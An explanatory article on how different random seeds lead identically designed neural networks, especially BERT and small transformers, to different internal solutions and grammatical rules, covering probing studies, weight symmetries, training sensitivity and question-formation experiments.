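# How random initialisation changes the way identical neural networks process language

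## Seeds, layers and the two meanings of hierarchy

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Random initialisation sets these weights to random values before training, which then adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well. Two networks with the same design, data and training procedure therefore start as different functions, and they usually end as different functions too. They may score equally well but still use different grammatical rules or internal parts to process language. Researchers study these differences by training the same network many times from different random starting weights.

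Most of this work concerns language models, which learn to predict words or pieces of words, called tokens, from the text around them. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of this error over billions of tokens. Because the loss is an average, two networks may reach the same loss while making their mistakes on different sentences.

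### What a seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers with a fixed recipe that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. In language model training, the seed usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the training text. A run is one complete training from one seed.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues retrained BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, from 25 seeds. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. In each run, the software drew the layers' initial weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off, so the weights began as small random numbers unrelated to language. Some randomness is necessary because if all the weights in a layer started equal, its units would compute the same thing, receive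 the same corrections and remain identical.

The seed can change the content of the training sequences as well as their order. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the software shuffled whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so each new seed produced sequences that no other run contained. Differences between two such runs may therefore come from the initial weights, the data, or both together.

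### One sentence inside a transformer

BERT and almost all later language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The smaller standard BERT model has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. For example, BERT might have to fill in the hidden word "are" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. At this stage the vector for "keys" reflects the word and its position, and nothing about its neighbours. It is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream for token *i* after layer ℓ is

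h_i(ℓ) = h_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

where a_i(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads and m_i(ℓ) from a small network that works on each token separately. Since layers add to the stream, information that layer 2 writes can still be present at layer 10, unless something in between cancels it.

Information passes from one token to another only through attention heads. For each token, a head gives every token in the sentence a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of their vectors to the stream. BERT has 12 heads in every layer. To predict "are" rather than "is" in the gap, one or more heads must carry the information that "keys" is plural to the verb's position, past the singular "cabinet". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the gap into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

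Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, used this same sentence to examine head 11 in layer 2. They treated its attention weights as strengths of connection between words and extracted the tree with the greatest total strength. The tree linked each "the" to its noun and "keys" to "are", though they had specified "are" as the root in advance. This single example illustrates what a head can encode, but it does not establish that BERT relies on that head for agreement.

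A more common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label from a network's internal activations. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, collects one layer's activations for many sentences, and trains the probe to predict, say, whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is available at that layer. It is less clear how much of that success comes from training the network, because even a random network preserves much of the information in its input. Jawahar and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on an untrained BERT. Using the top layer, a probe classified sentences by length with about 91% accuracy in the untrained network and 69.5% in the trained one.

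### Two things called hierarchical

Linguists divide language into the levels of sounds, word forms, syntax, meaning and discourse. When researchers write that a network processes language hierarchically, they often mean that these levels are easiest to read from different layers, with simple properties in the lower layers and abstract ones in the higher layers. This arrangement is the layer hierarchy, which concerns where information is located in the network.

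The other sense comes from grammar and concerns the rule that the network's output follows. Sentences have nested structure. In the example, "to the cabinet" sits inside the larger phrase headed by "keys", and the verb agrees with that head. A network that follows this hierarchical rule produces "are", while one that follows a linear rule, such as agreeing with the nearest noun, produces "is". Both rules give the same answer for "The key to the cabinet is on the table", so which rule a network has learned cannot be determined from its score on such sentences, however many it sees. Experiments on how networks turn English statements into questions use the same kind of ambiguity.

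Neither property implies the other. A network could represent word forms in its low layers and meaning in its high ones and still make its verbs agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. It could also follow nested structure while drawing on information from every layer at once. If ten runs split between "is" and "are", their layers may still be arranged the same way.

One experiment by Jawahar and colleagues connects the two meanings of hierarchy. They trained a classifier on each layer of BERT to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With one noun of the opposite number in between, layer 1 fell to 40.4%, which is worse than chance and roughly what one would expect if the classifier relied on the nearby noun. Layer 8 still reached 75.7%. In this BERT model, information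 that fits the hierarchical rule became easier to read with depth, though with four misleading nouns even layer 8 dropped to 45.5%. These figures all describe a classifier the researchers added, and BERT's own choice of verb could differ.

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model does is wide. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, measured both in 32 transformers of up to 8 billion weights. They trained probes to rebuild the grammatical tree of a sentence from a model's internal representations. One probe learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² between two words' vectors approximates the number of links between the words in the tree. Its score is the share of true links it recovers. To test the models' behaviour, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "Many girls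 insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The tree scores did not predict the grammar scores. With the matrix probe, the fitted line explained about 5% of the variation between models, and its slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Agarwal and colleagues also checked the link that determines which sentence in a pair is grammatical, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe's success coincided with the model's in only 40 to 60% of cases. A sample of 32 models could miss a modest relation, and many BLiMP pairs do not distinguish a hierarchical rule from a linear one. Still, given this result, recovering a tree from a model does not prove that the model uses it.

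### The standard picture of the layers

The claim that language models have a layer hierarchy goes back mainly to two studies of BERT from 2019. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared the network with older language software, which first labelled the parts of speech, then found the phrases, and so on up to meaning. Their probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights, so a large weight marked a useful layer. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. On average, the tasks followed the textbook order from lower to higher layers: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

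Individual sentences could depart from that order, with a question of meaning resolved before a simpler label. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes had identified "toronto" by layer 2 or 3 as the one being smoked, or beaten. Their label for "toronto" changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7.

Jawahar and colleagues used ten simpler tasks and probed each layer by itself. They summed up the result as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Their scores, in per cent, allow a closer look:

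| Task | Level assigned | Best layer | Score there | Gain over untrained BERT (points) | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 | 69.5 |
| Which word occurs | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | syntax | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntax | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntax | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 | 86.4 |
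| Subject number | meaning | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 | 84.0 |
| Object number | meaning | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 | 78.7 |
| Tense | meaning | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 | 89.5 |
| Two clauses swapped | meaning | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 | 74.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced | meaning | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 | 65.2 |

The surface tasks clearly peak early. The syntax and meaning tasks are much harder to tell apart, since all of them except the last peak between layers 6 and 9. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) computed the rank correlation between the tasks' best layers and their supposed levels, which would be 1 if the two orders agreed perfectly and about 0 if they were unrelated. It was 0.60 over all ten tasks and 0.27 without the two surface tasks. They also pointed out that the tense score varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so its best layer means very little, and they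 agreed with a reviewer that subject number is arguably not a matter of meaning at all.

One criticism of Tenney, Das and Pavlick's 2019 study is that the evidence for the most semantic tasks is spread so thinly across the layers that an average layer number does not show where it is. One of the study's two averages correlates strongly with the textbook order of tasks (0.93), but the other correlates only weakly (0.32).

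Niu and colleagues trained a probe from 20 different seeds on the same, unchanged BERT and found that the layers it relied on varied with the seed. In the task with swapped neighbouring words, one probe seed drew on layer 12 for a noticeable group of sentences and another did not. Two BERTs may therefore appear to have different layer profiles only because their probes started from different seeds. A fair comparison has to show a larger difference between the BERTs than probe seeds produce alone.

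The standard picture holds only as a tendency. De Vries and colleagues (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order of tasks in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, with the information for each task distributed over several layers. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of these, 56 reported where probes did best, most often in the middle layers. Most of those studies described syntax as stronger there but did not confine it to those layers, and the line between "middle" and "upper" varied between studies. The evidence also relies heavily on BERT, which supplies 30% of all the results in the review, or 58% with its variants.

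Newer models show a similar pattern. In most of the models that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the tree probe did best at a middle layer, usually somewhat before the halfway point. In 25 models, from the original BERT to the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, probes of single words in six languages could read a word's identity easily in the early layers but less easily in deeper ones. The word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed readable in every layer, so not every property is tied to a particular layer.

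### Twenty-five models and twenty-five runs

A survey of 25 models is easy to mistake for a test of stability. The models differ in size, architecture, training text and objective, and each normally enters the comparison with a single seed. Write the best layer for some task, in model *m* trained from seed *s*, as

Y(m, s) = μ + A(m) + B(m, s)

where μ is the overall average, A(m) the effect of the model's design and data, and B(m, s) the effect of the seed. With one seed per model, the data contain only the sum of A and B. If two models disagree, nobody can tell whether the design or the seed is responsible. Close agreement is more informative, because a large seed effect would normally have scattered the results. But it covers only the quantity that the researchers measured. Twenty-five models may all have their clearest syntax in the middle layers and still divide the work among their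 attention heads in 25 different ways.

Sellam and colleagues also have 25 networks, but theirs are all BERTs with the same architecture, corpus and training settings, and differ only in the seed. Such collections are rare because training them takes so much computation. Each of these runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Most researchers download one finished model and study that. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the *artifact*, the particular network tested, from the *procedure* that produced it, meaning the architecture, data, loss function and way of drawing the initial weights. The layer scores in the table above and the tree from head 11 in layer 2 are facts about an artifact. They don't show whether syntax would still have been easiest to read in the middle layers, or whether any head would have linked "keys" to "are", if Google had trained BERT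 from another seed.

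## Why different starting weights can lead to different solutions

With another seed, head 4 rather than head 11 in BERT's layer 2 might have linked "keys" to "are", which would change only the numbering of the heads. Or perhaps no head would have linked them, because the network had found another way to process the sentence. Comparing the weights number by number does not distinguish these two cases.

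### Different weights, same function

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how weights can differ harmlessly. It takes a number *x* and returns

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each unit has an incoming weight *w* and an outgoing weight *v*. Suppose that one run ends with w₁ = 1, v₁ = 2 for the first unit and w₂ = 3, v₂ = −1 for the second, and that another run ends with the two units exchanged. The first network computes 2 tanh(x) − tanh(3x) and the second computes −tanh(3x) + 2 tanh(x). All four weights differ, yet the outputs agree for every *x*.

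Two units in the same layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the output. This property is called permutation symmetry, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) names it as one reason why two trainings of the same language model are hard to compare. The starting weights of every unit come from the same random distribution, so either order is equally likely, and chance determines which unit ends up with which job. The same holds for attention heads within a layer. BERT's 12 heads per layer can be arranged in 479,001,600 different orders without changing the output, provided that the weights that read from each head move with it. A head's number therefore doesn't show which head matches it in another run, so researchers have to match heads by what they do.

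Comparing the weights of the two small networks directly can be misleading. The networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights produces a network that computes a different one. Both original networks return 0.53 at x = 1. In the averaged network, both units have w = 2 and v = 0.5, so it computes tanh(2x) and returns 0.96 at x = 1.

The residual stream allows a further kind of harmless change. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix *A*, does its work, and writes the result *z* back through another matrix *B*. Now take a rotation *R*, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every vector *h* in the stream by *Rh*, every reading matrix *A* by *ARᵀ*, and every writing matrix *B* by *RB*. Then

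(ARᵀ)(Rh) = Ah and (RB)z = R(Bz)

The first equation means that each layer receives the same numbers as before. The second means that the layer's output is already rotated when it is added to the stream. If the tokens' starting vectors are also rotated by *R*, and the matrix that makes the final prediction absorbs *Rᵀ*, the model gives exactly the same output. But each of the 768 numbers in the stream can now be a mixture of all the old ones. A linear probe trained on the original model would generally fail on the rotated model, but a new probe trained on the rotated model could do just as well.

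The algebra leaves out the rescaling steps between layers. Dividing a vector by its length is compatible with rotation, because rotation preserves length. But BERT also subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers and multiplies each number by its own learned factor, and an arbitrary rotation interferes with both operations. Only some rotations, such as reordering the coordinates, are therefore exact symmetries of BERT as built. Finding out how closely a rotation relates two trained models requires aligning their representations and measuring how well they match.

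### Different functions, same score

Some differences between runs remain after any renumbering or rotation. Several functions may fit the training data equally well, so the loss does not favour any one of them. This is usually called underspecification, after work by D'Amour and colleagues. Van der Wal and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that slight variations in pretraining can lead to substantially different outcomes.

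A model with two weights shows how the starting point can determine the result. It receives two clues, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1. The clues always match in training, just as the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural in many simple sentences. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should equal the clues' shared value, so its squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The slope of this error is the same for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value.

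Suppose run A starts with weights (0.3, −0.1) and run B with (−0.2, 0.4). Training adds 0.4 to every weight, so A ends at (0.7, 0.3) and B at (0.2, 0.8), both with zero error. When the clues conflict, with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, A returns 0.4 because it follows the first clue, while B returns −0.6 because it follows the second. More training on the same data would never remove this difference. In larger networks, the slope depends on all the current weights, so the solution depends on the route a run takes as well as its starting point.

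In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds for each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the accuracies were bimodal, meaning that one cluster of runs handled the longer numbers and another failed. Single-layer models had perfect accuracy on the trained lengths but failed on longer sums, however wide the models were.

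The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which has no pass mark. They added this measure because the original scoring counts an answer with 39 correct digits out of 40 as wrong, which might have produced the clusters.

Their experiment with a pretrained language model, the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, suggests when such splits are likely. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with different random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10% the runs split, with some still near zero and others at 25% (the score from guessing) or above. Once questions made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored at about the guessing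 level or better. A model three times the size reached that point with only 10% questions. A split that looks like a fixed property of the seed can therefore disappear with more relevant data or a larger model. This is a less clear example of different solutions than the two-clue model, though, because the failing runs had not found an equally good solution to the questions.

On familiar inputs, the differences in overall quality can be tiny. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Most of this research uses image networks because they take little enough compute to train in such numbers. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Most of that gap came from which photographs happened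 to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

The reason is that the runs made nearly independent mistakes. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify photograph *i*, and an error on one photograph tells nothing about errors on others, then the variance of accuracy over *n* photographs is

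(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. After removing the noise caused by the test set's limited size, Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracy on new photographs of the same kind had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on the larger ImageNet collection and estimated the same quantity at 0.034 points for ordinary photographs but 0.257 for sketches of the same objects, which were unlike the training images. Jordan connects this difference with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that initialisation affects the outcome more when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. Initialisation also matters more for such inputs in the two-clue model.

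### How small a difference is enough

The two-clue model preserves a difference between starting weights without enlarging it, but networks with hidden layers can enlarge it greatly. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. Before the second training, they changed one weight by the smallest step the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, but they were no longer the same network. Summers and Dinneen repeated the test with many different weights, in this classifier and in a small language model, and found that such a change produced roughly as much variation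 as redrawing all the random numbers. A linear model, which has no hidden layer, stayed close to its original training path.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when in training a network is this sensitive. They trained one network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both to the end on identical data in identical order. To measure how far the two had separated they used the loss barrier. Take the straight line between the two final sets of weights, θ and θ′, and compute the loss *L* at each point along it:

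barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′)], with α between 0 and 1

The barrier is how much the loss rises along the straight line between two networks' weights. If it is close to zero, the networks lie in the same valley of the loss, and one can average their weights without raising the loss much. A high barrier means that the line passes through a region where the loss is much higher than at either end.

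Disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbance 0.5% of the way through training had a much smaller effect, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights still mattered. Using wider, shallower networks and increasing the step size more slowly early in training made the start of training less sensitive, but even together they did not remove the effect.

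Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, as in the two-unit example. To test whether a different ordering of units explained the barriers, Kwok and colleagues searched for the reordering that brought the two networks' weights closest together, but the barriers did not shrink. The search may have missed a better reordering. Even so, reordering is an unlikely explanation, because the same method somewhat lowers barriers between networks from unrelated starting points, and these networks began as near-identical copies.

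An earlier experiment by Summers and Dinneen seems to contradict this timetable. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the randomness differ, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it differed from the beginning. But Kwok and colleagues make one small change and keep everything else equal, whereas in the earlier experiment new differences enter at every step until the end. A network can become robust to a single small change and still drift under constant ones. Kwok and colleagues also measure barriers rather than the spread of accuracy.

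Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained language models were orders of magnitude more stable in fine-tuning than randomly initialised networks, but longer pretraining did not always increase stability. When they fine-tuned one of Sellam and colleagues' BERTs from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports another. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

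The most ambitious explanation of this sensitivity comes from Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*. The set of starting weights from which training reaches a given end state is that state's basin. Usually a basin has an interior, and a run that starts well inside it ends in the same place after a small disturbance. A riddled basin is full of holes at every scale, so arbitrarily close to any starting point there are others that lead elsewhere. Ly and Gong let f(ε) be the probability that two runs whose starting weights differ by ε reach different end states, and fitted

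f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

With φ = 1, halving the difference halves the risk. For a network with two tanh units, the same as the one above apart from constant factors, they found φ = 0.0126. Halving the risk then requires shrinking the difference by a factor of 2^(1/0.0126), or almost 24 orders of magnitude.

In one of the toy network's two main end states, the hidden units become identical. In the other, they become mirror images, with both weights of one unit reversed in sign. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing both signs leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so the two end states are equivalent by symmetry. The toy result therefore shows that weights can be unpredictable, but not that behaviour can be.

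Ly and Gong also trained a reduced image network on handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels, and kept the order of the data fixed. When they flipped the last bit of one starting weight at a time, 60.7% of the resulting networks reached one particular end state and the rest reached others. Training on an ordinary processor, where calculations are exactly repeatable and identical starting weights give identical results, gave an exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002, so accumulated rounding differences between repeated runs cannot explain the different end states.

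The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026 extends the work to about 500,000 networks, including BERTs that classify film reviews, and compares the networks' predictions. According to a Chinese news article, 新浪网's *自然·机器智能：只差一个比特，AI为何走向不同结局？* (2026), the share of inputs on which two networks disagreed levelled off at about 2.9% as their starting points moved closer together, rather than falling towards zero. This is much better evidence of real differences than the toy model's end states are. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, made the results reproducible but usually less accurate, including in BERT fine-tuning. For deep networks, these results are consistent with riddled basins, but the mechanism has been proved only for the minimal model. None of the experiments pretrains a language model from random weights.

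### Initial weights or data order?

If changing one weight produces nearly the full variation between runs, a new set of initial weights is clearly enough to do the same, but the variation may also arise without one. Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed and varied one at a time, and Jordan later did the same. The figures below are the share of test cases on which two runs made different predictions.

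| Study | Network and data | What differed between the runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | image network, CIFAR-10 | initial weights only | 10.7% |
| | | data order only | 10.6% |
| | | all sources | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | small language model, newspaper text | initial weights only | 17.3% |
| | | all sources | 17.4% |
| Jordan | image network, CIFAR-10 | one initial weight, multiplied by 1.001 | 5.14% |
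| | | all sources | 5.19% |

The near-equality is odd at first sight. If initial weights and data order each contributed a separate share, changing both should produce more variation than changing either. To see what is going on, write the result of a run with weight seed *i* and data seed *j* as

Y(i, j) = μ + W(i) + D(j) + I(i, j)

W is the part of the variation due to the initial weights whatever the data order, D is the part due to the data order whatever the weights, and I is the part that depends on the particular combination. The variation between runs is W + I when only the weight seed differs, D + I when only the data seed differs, and W + D + I when both differ. These three totals can be equal only if W and D contribute almost nothing. On this reading, a set of starting weights that does well with one data order has little or no advantage with another.

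When researchers vary one seed at a time, their results depend on the values they chose for the other seeds. A factorial design avoids this by training every combination. Five weight seeds and five data seeds give a grid of 25 runs, as many as Sellam and colleagues trained. Row averages estimate W, column averages estimate D, and the remainder in each cell estimates I, along with any hardware noise. When a single seed sets both the weights and the data, researchers see only the diagonal of the grid and cannot separate W, D and I.

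How much the initial weights matter relative to other sources of variation may also depend on the length of training. After 64 passes through CIFAR-10, Jordan found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points from initial weights alone and 0.160 from all sources. After four passes the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the other sources added to the variation. Earlier studies that Jordan reviews also disagree. Two found that the initial weights had more influence than the data order, and one found that they had less. It's unclear whether language models behave more like the short runs or the long ones. The Pythia models, the family that van der Wal and colleagues retrained, go through their training text about once but take 143,000 training steps, far more than Jordan's classifiers.

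Researchers have separated the effects of initial weights and data order in language models since at least 2020, when Dodge and colleagues studied both in the fine-tuning of BERT. They fine-tuned the larger standard BERT many times and kept the best run, which improved its validation scores substantially. Jordan later checked whether such gains were real by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. In the smaller model, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points, and the seeds that did best on the validation data were barely better than average on the test data. In the larger model, it was 2.08 points, so some runs really were better. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, with only a small added part starting at random, so we can learn little from these results about the random weights from which pretraining begins.

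The 45 new Pythia runs start from random weights, but each seed also changes the training sequences, so nobody can attribute their differences to initialisation alone. Accuracy was generally consistent across the runs, but their individual answers agreed only moderately. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, settled at about 0.5. The image networks showed the same pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues have also released the shuffled text for each seed, so others could train models with new initial weights on exactly the same sequences and begin to test the remaining combinations of initial weights and training order.

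## Grammar experiments in which equal training scores hide opposite rules

The 45 new Pythia runs often answer the same test item differently, but that doesn't show that they follow different rules, because two runs could have learned the same rule and still make unrelated mistakes. To detect a difference in rules, researchers need a task on which two rules give the same answers throughout training but different answers on the test. The best-studied task of this kind is turning English statements into questions.

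### Two rules for one question

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front, so "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Some statements contain two auxiliaries, and only one may move. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives the example "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where "doesn't" belongs to the relative clause "who doesn't sing" and "does" belongs to the main verb "move". The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

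| Statement | Question by the linear rule | Question by the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions are all like the first row. Any relative clause in them comes after the main verb, so the first auxiliary is also the main one, and the linear and hierarchical rules produce the same question from every training statement. Two networks that follow different rules can therefore assign the same high probability to every correct question, which gives them the same loss on these questions.

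The other half of the training examples are statements that the network has to copy unchanged. These can include clauses like "who doesn't sing", so training covers such sentences, but never as questions.

The out-of-distribution test consists only of statements like the one in the second row, and usually only the first word of the question counts. A network that follows the hierarchical rule starts with "does" and scores 100%, while one that follows the linear rule starts with "doesn't" and scores 0%. A score of 0% is as systematic as one of 100%, because a network that picked at random among the language's four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't) would score about 25%.

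A second task, tense inflection, uses the two agreement rules from the keys and cabinet example. The network has to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, where the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and the linear rule gives "smile". In training, the two nouns are either both singular or both plural.

### An early result from recurrent networks

An argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky made question formation a test case. Children rarely hear the questions that would settle which rule is right, yet they all learn the hierarchical one, so Chomsky concluded that they have an inborn preference for it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, looked for such a preference in recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words and trained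 each network design on them from 100 seeds.

In one design, a simple recurrent network with a form of attention, the typical run reproduced whole sentences perfectly on tests that resembled the training data. On the new kind of sentence, the share of questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% in one run to 90% in another. Nearly all the outputs began with one of the statement's two auxiliaries, so the 17% run must have moved the wrong one in about 83% of cases. These two runs leaned strongly towards opposite rules, but neither followed its rule every time.

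The design of the network mattered too. In another type of recurrent network, changing only the kind of attention raised the median score from 17% to 78%. That gap is smaller than the one between the best and worst seeds of the simple network, so a comparison based on one run of each design could easily have ranked them wrongly. Among the designs McCoy and colleagues tried, only networks built around each sentence's correct syntactic tree tended to follow the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

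### How the copied sentences change the outcome

Qin and colleagues studied why transformers learn one rule with some seeds and the other rule with others. They trained six-layer networks on question formation and four-layer networks on tense, with a vocabulary of 72 words, and used the same 50 seeds for each version of the training data. For question formation, they changed only the statements that the network copies.

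Some of these statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. All the networks reached 100% on familiar questions. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the runs strongly favoured it.

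Copying statements affects how a network forms questions. Qin and colleagues argue that a network which tracks sentence structure to predict the statements goes on to use that structure in its questions. These networks learn to predict every word in the sequence, including the words of the original statement. To predict "are" well after "The keys that unlock the cabinet", a network has to link the verb back to "keys". Counting words back from the verb doesn't reliably find the subject, because such clauses vary in length. In right-branching sentences the subject is close to its verb, so a shortcut is enough.

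Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching statements and 1% centre-embedded ones, the runs consistently scored 0%, so they had learned the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed that last 1%, the scores rose to about 25% because the networks were now guessing and followed neither rule.

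The tense task gave a similar result. With 5% centre-embedded sentences, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". As that share approached 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of sentence.

### Runs that settle and runs that do not

The final score alone can be misleading, since some runs swing between high and low scores until the end of training. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation of its out-of-distribution accuracy:

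TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and |T| is the number of checkpoints, about 150 over 300,000 training steps. A run that stayed at 0% has a total variation of 0. A run that rose once from 0% to 100% and stayed there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points. A run that moved up or down by 30 points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 30, even if it finished at 100%.

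In five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements, the stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%. The mixture affected how many runs became stable and which rule they followed. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, the stable runs split between the two rules, although they had the same architecture and training examples. Qin and colleagues found a clearly bimodal pattern only after setting the unstable runs aside.

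The link between stability and extreme scores may be partly expected, because a small update to a network's weights can change many of its answers if it only slightly prefers "does" to "doesn't", but not if its preference is strong. But a stable run could have ended at 60% by applying one rule to some types of sentence and the other rule to the rest, and none did so in these mixtures.

Qin and colleagues measured how varied the copied statements were by counting their different syntactic trees, treating two sentences as having the same tree if they differ only in their words. With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the networks memorised particular structures instead of learning a general rule. After training with a single centre-embedded tree, they applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that structure or a similar one and guessed on sentences with less similar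 structures. With 5 to 20 trees, training became unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The seed's influence therefore depends on the data, and a sufficiently varied training set can almost remove it.

On the original training data, every run scored 0% on the new sentences for a period just after its training loss levelled off. The runs diverged only later, when some began to produce hierarchical questions and others did not, or did so only for a while. A run that finishes at 0% might therefore have switched with more training, in which case the seed would determine when the run switches rather than which rule it ends up with.

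### Small networks agree, larger ones split

Zhao and colleagues, whose addition experiments also produced two clusters, trained question-formation networks for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues, using 80 seeds for each setting. The split remained, so it is less likely that the runs at 0% just needed a little more time, though a very late switch is still possible.

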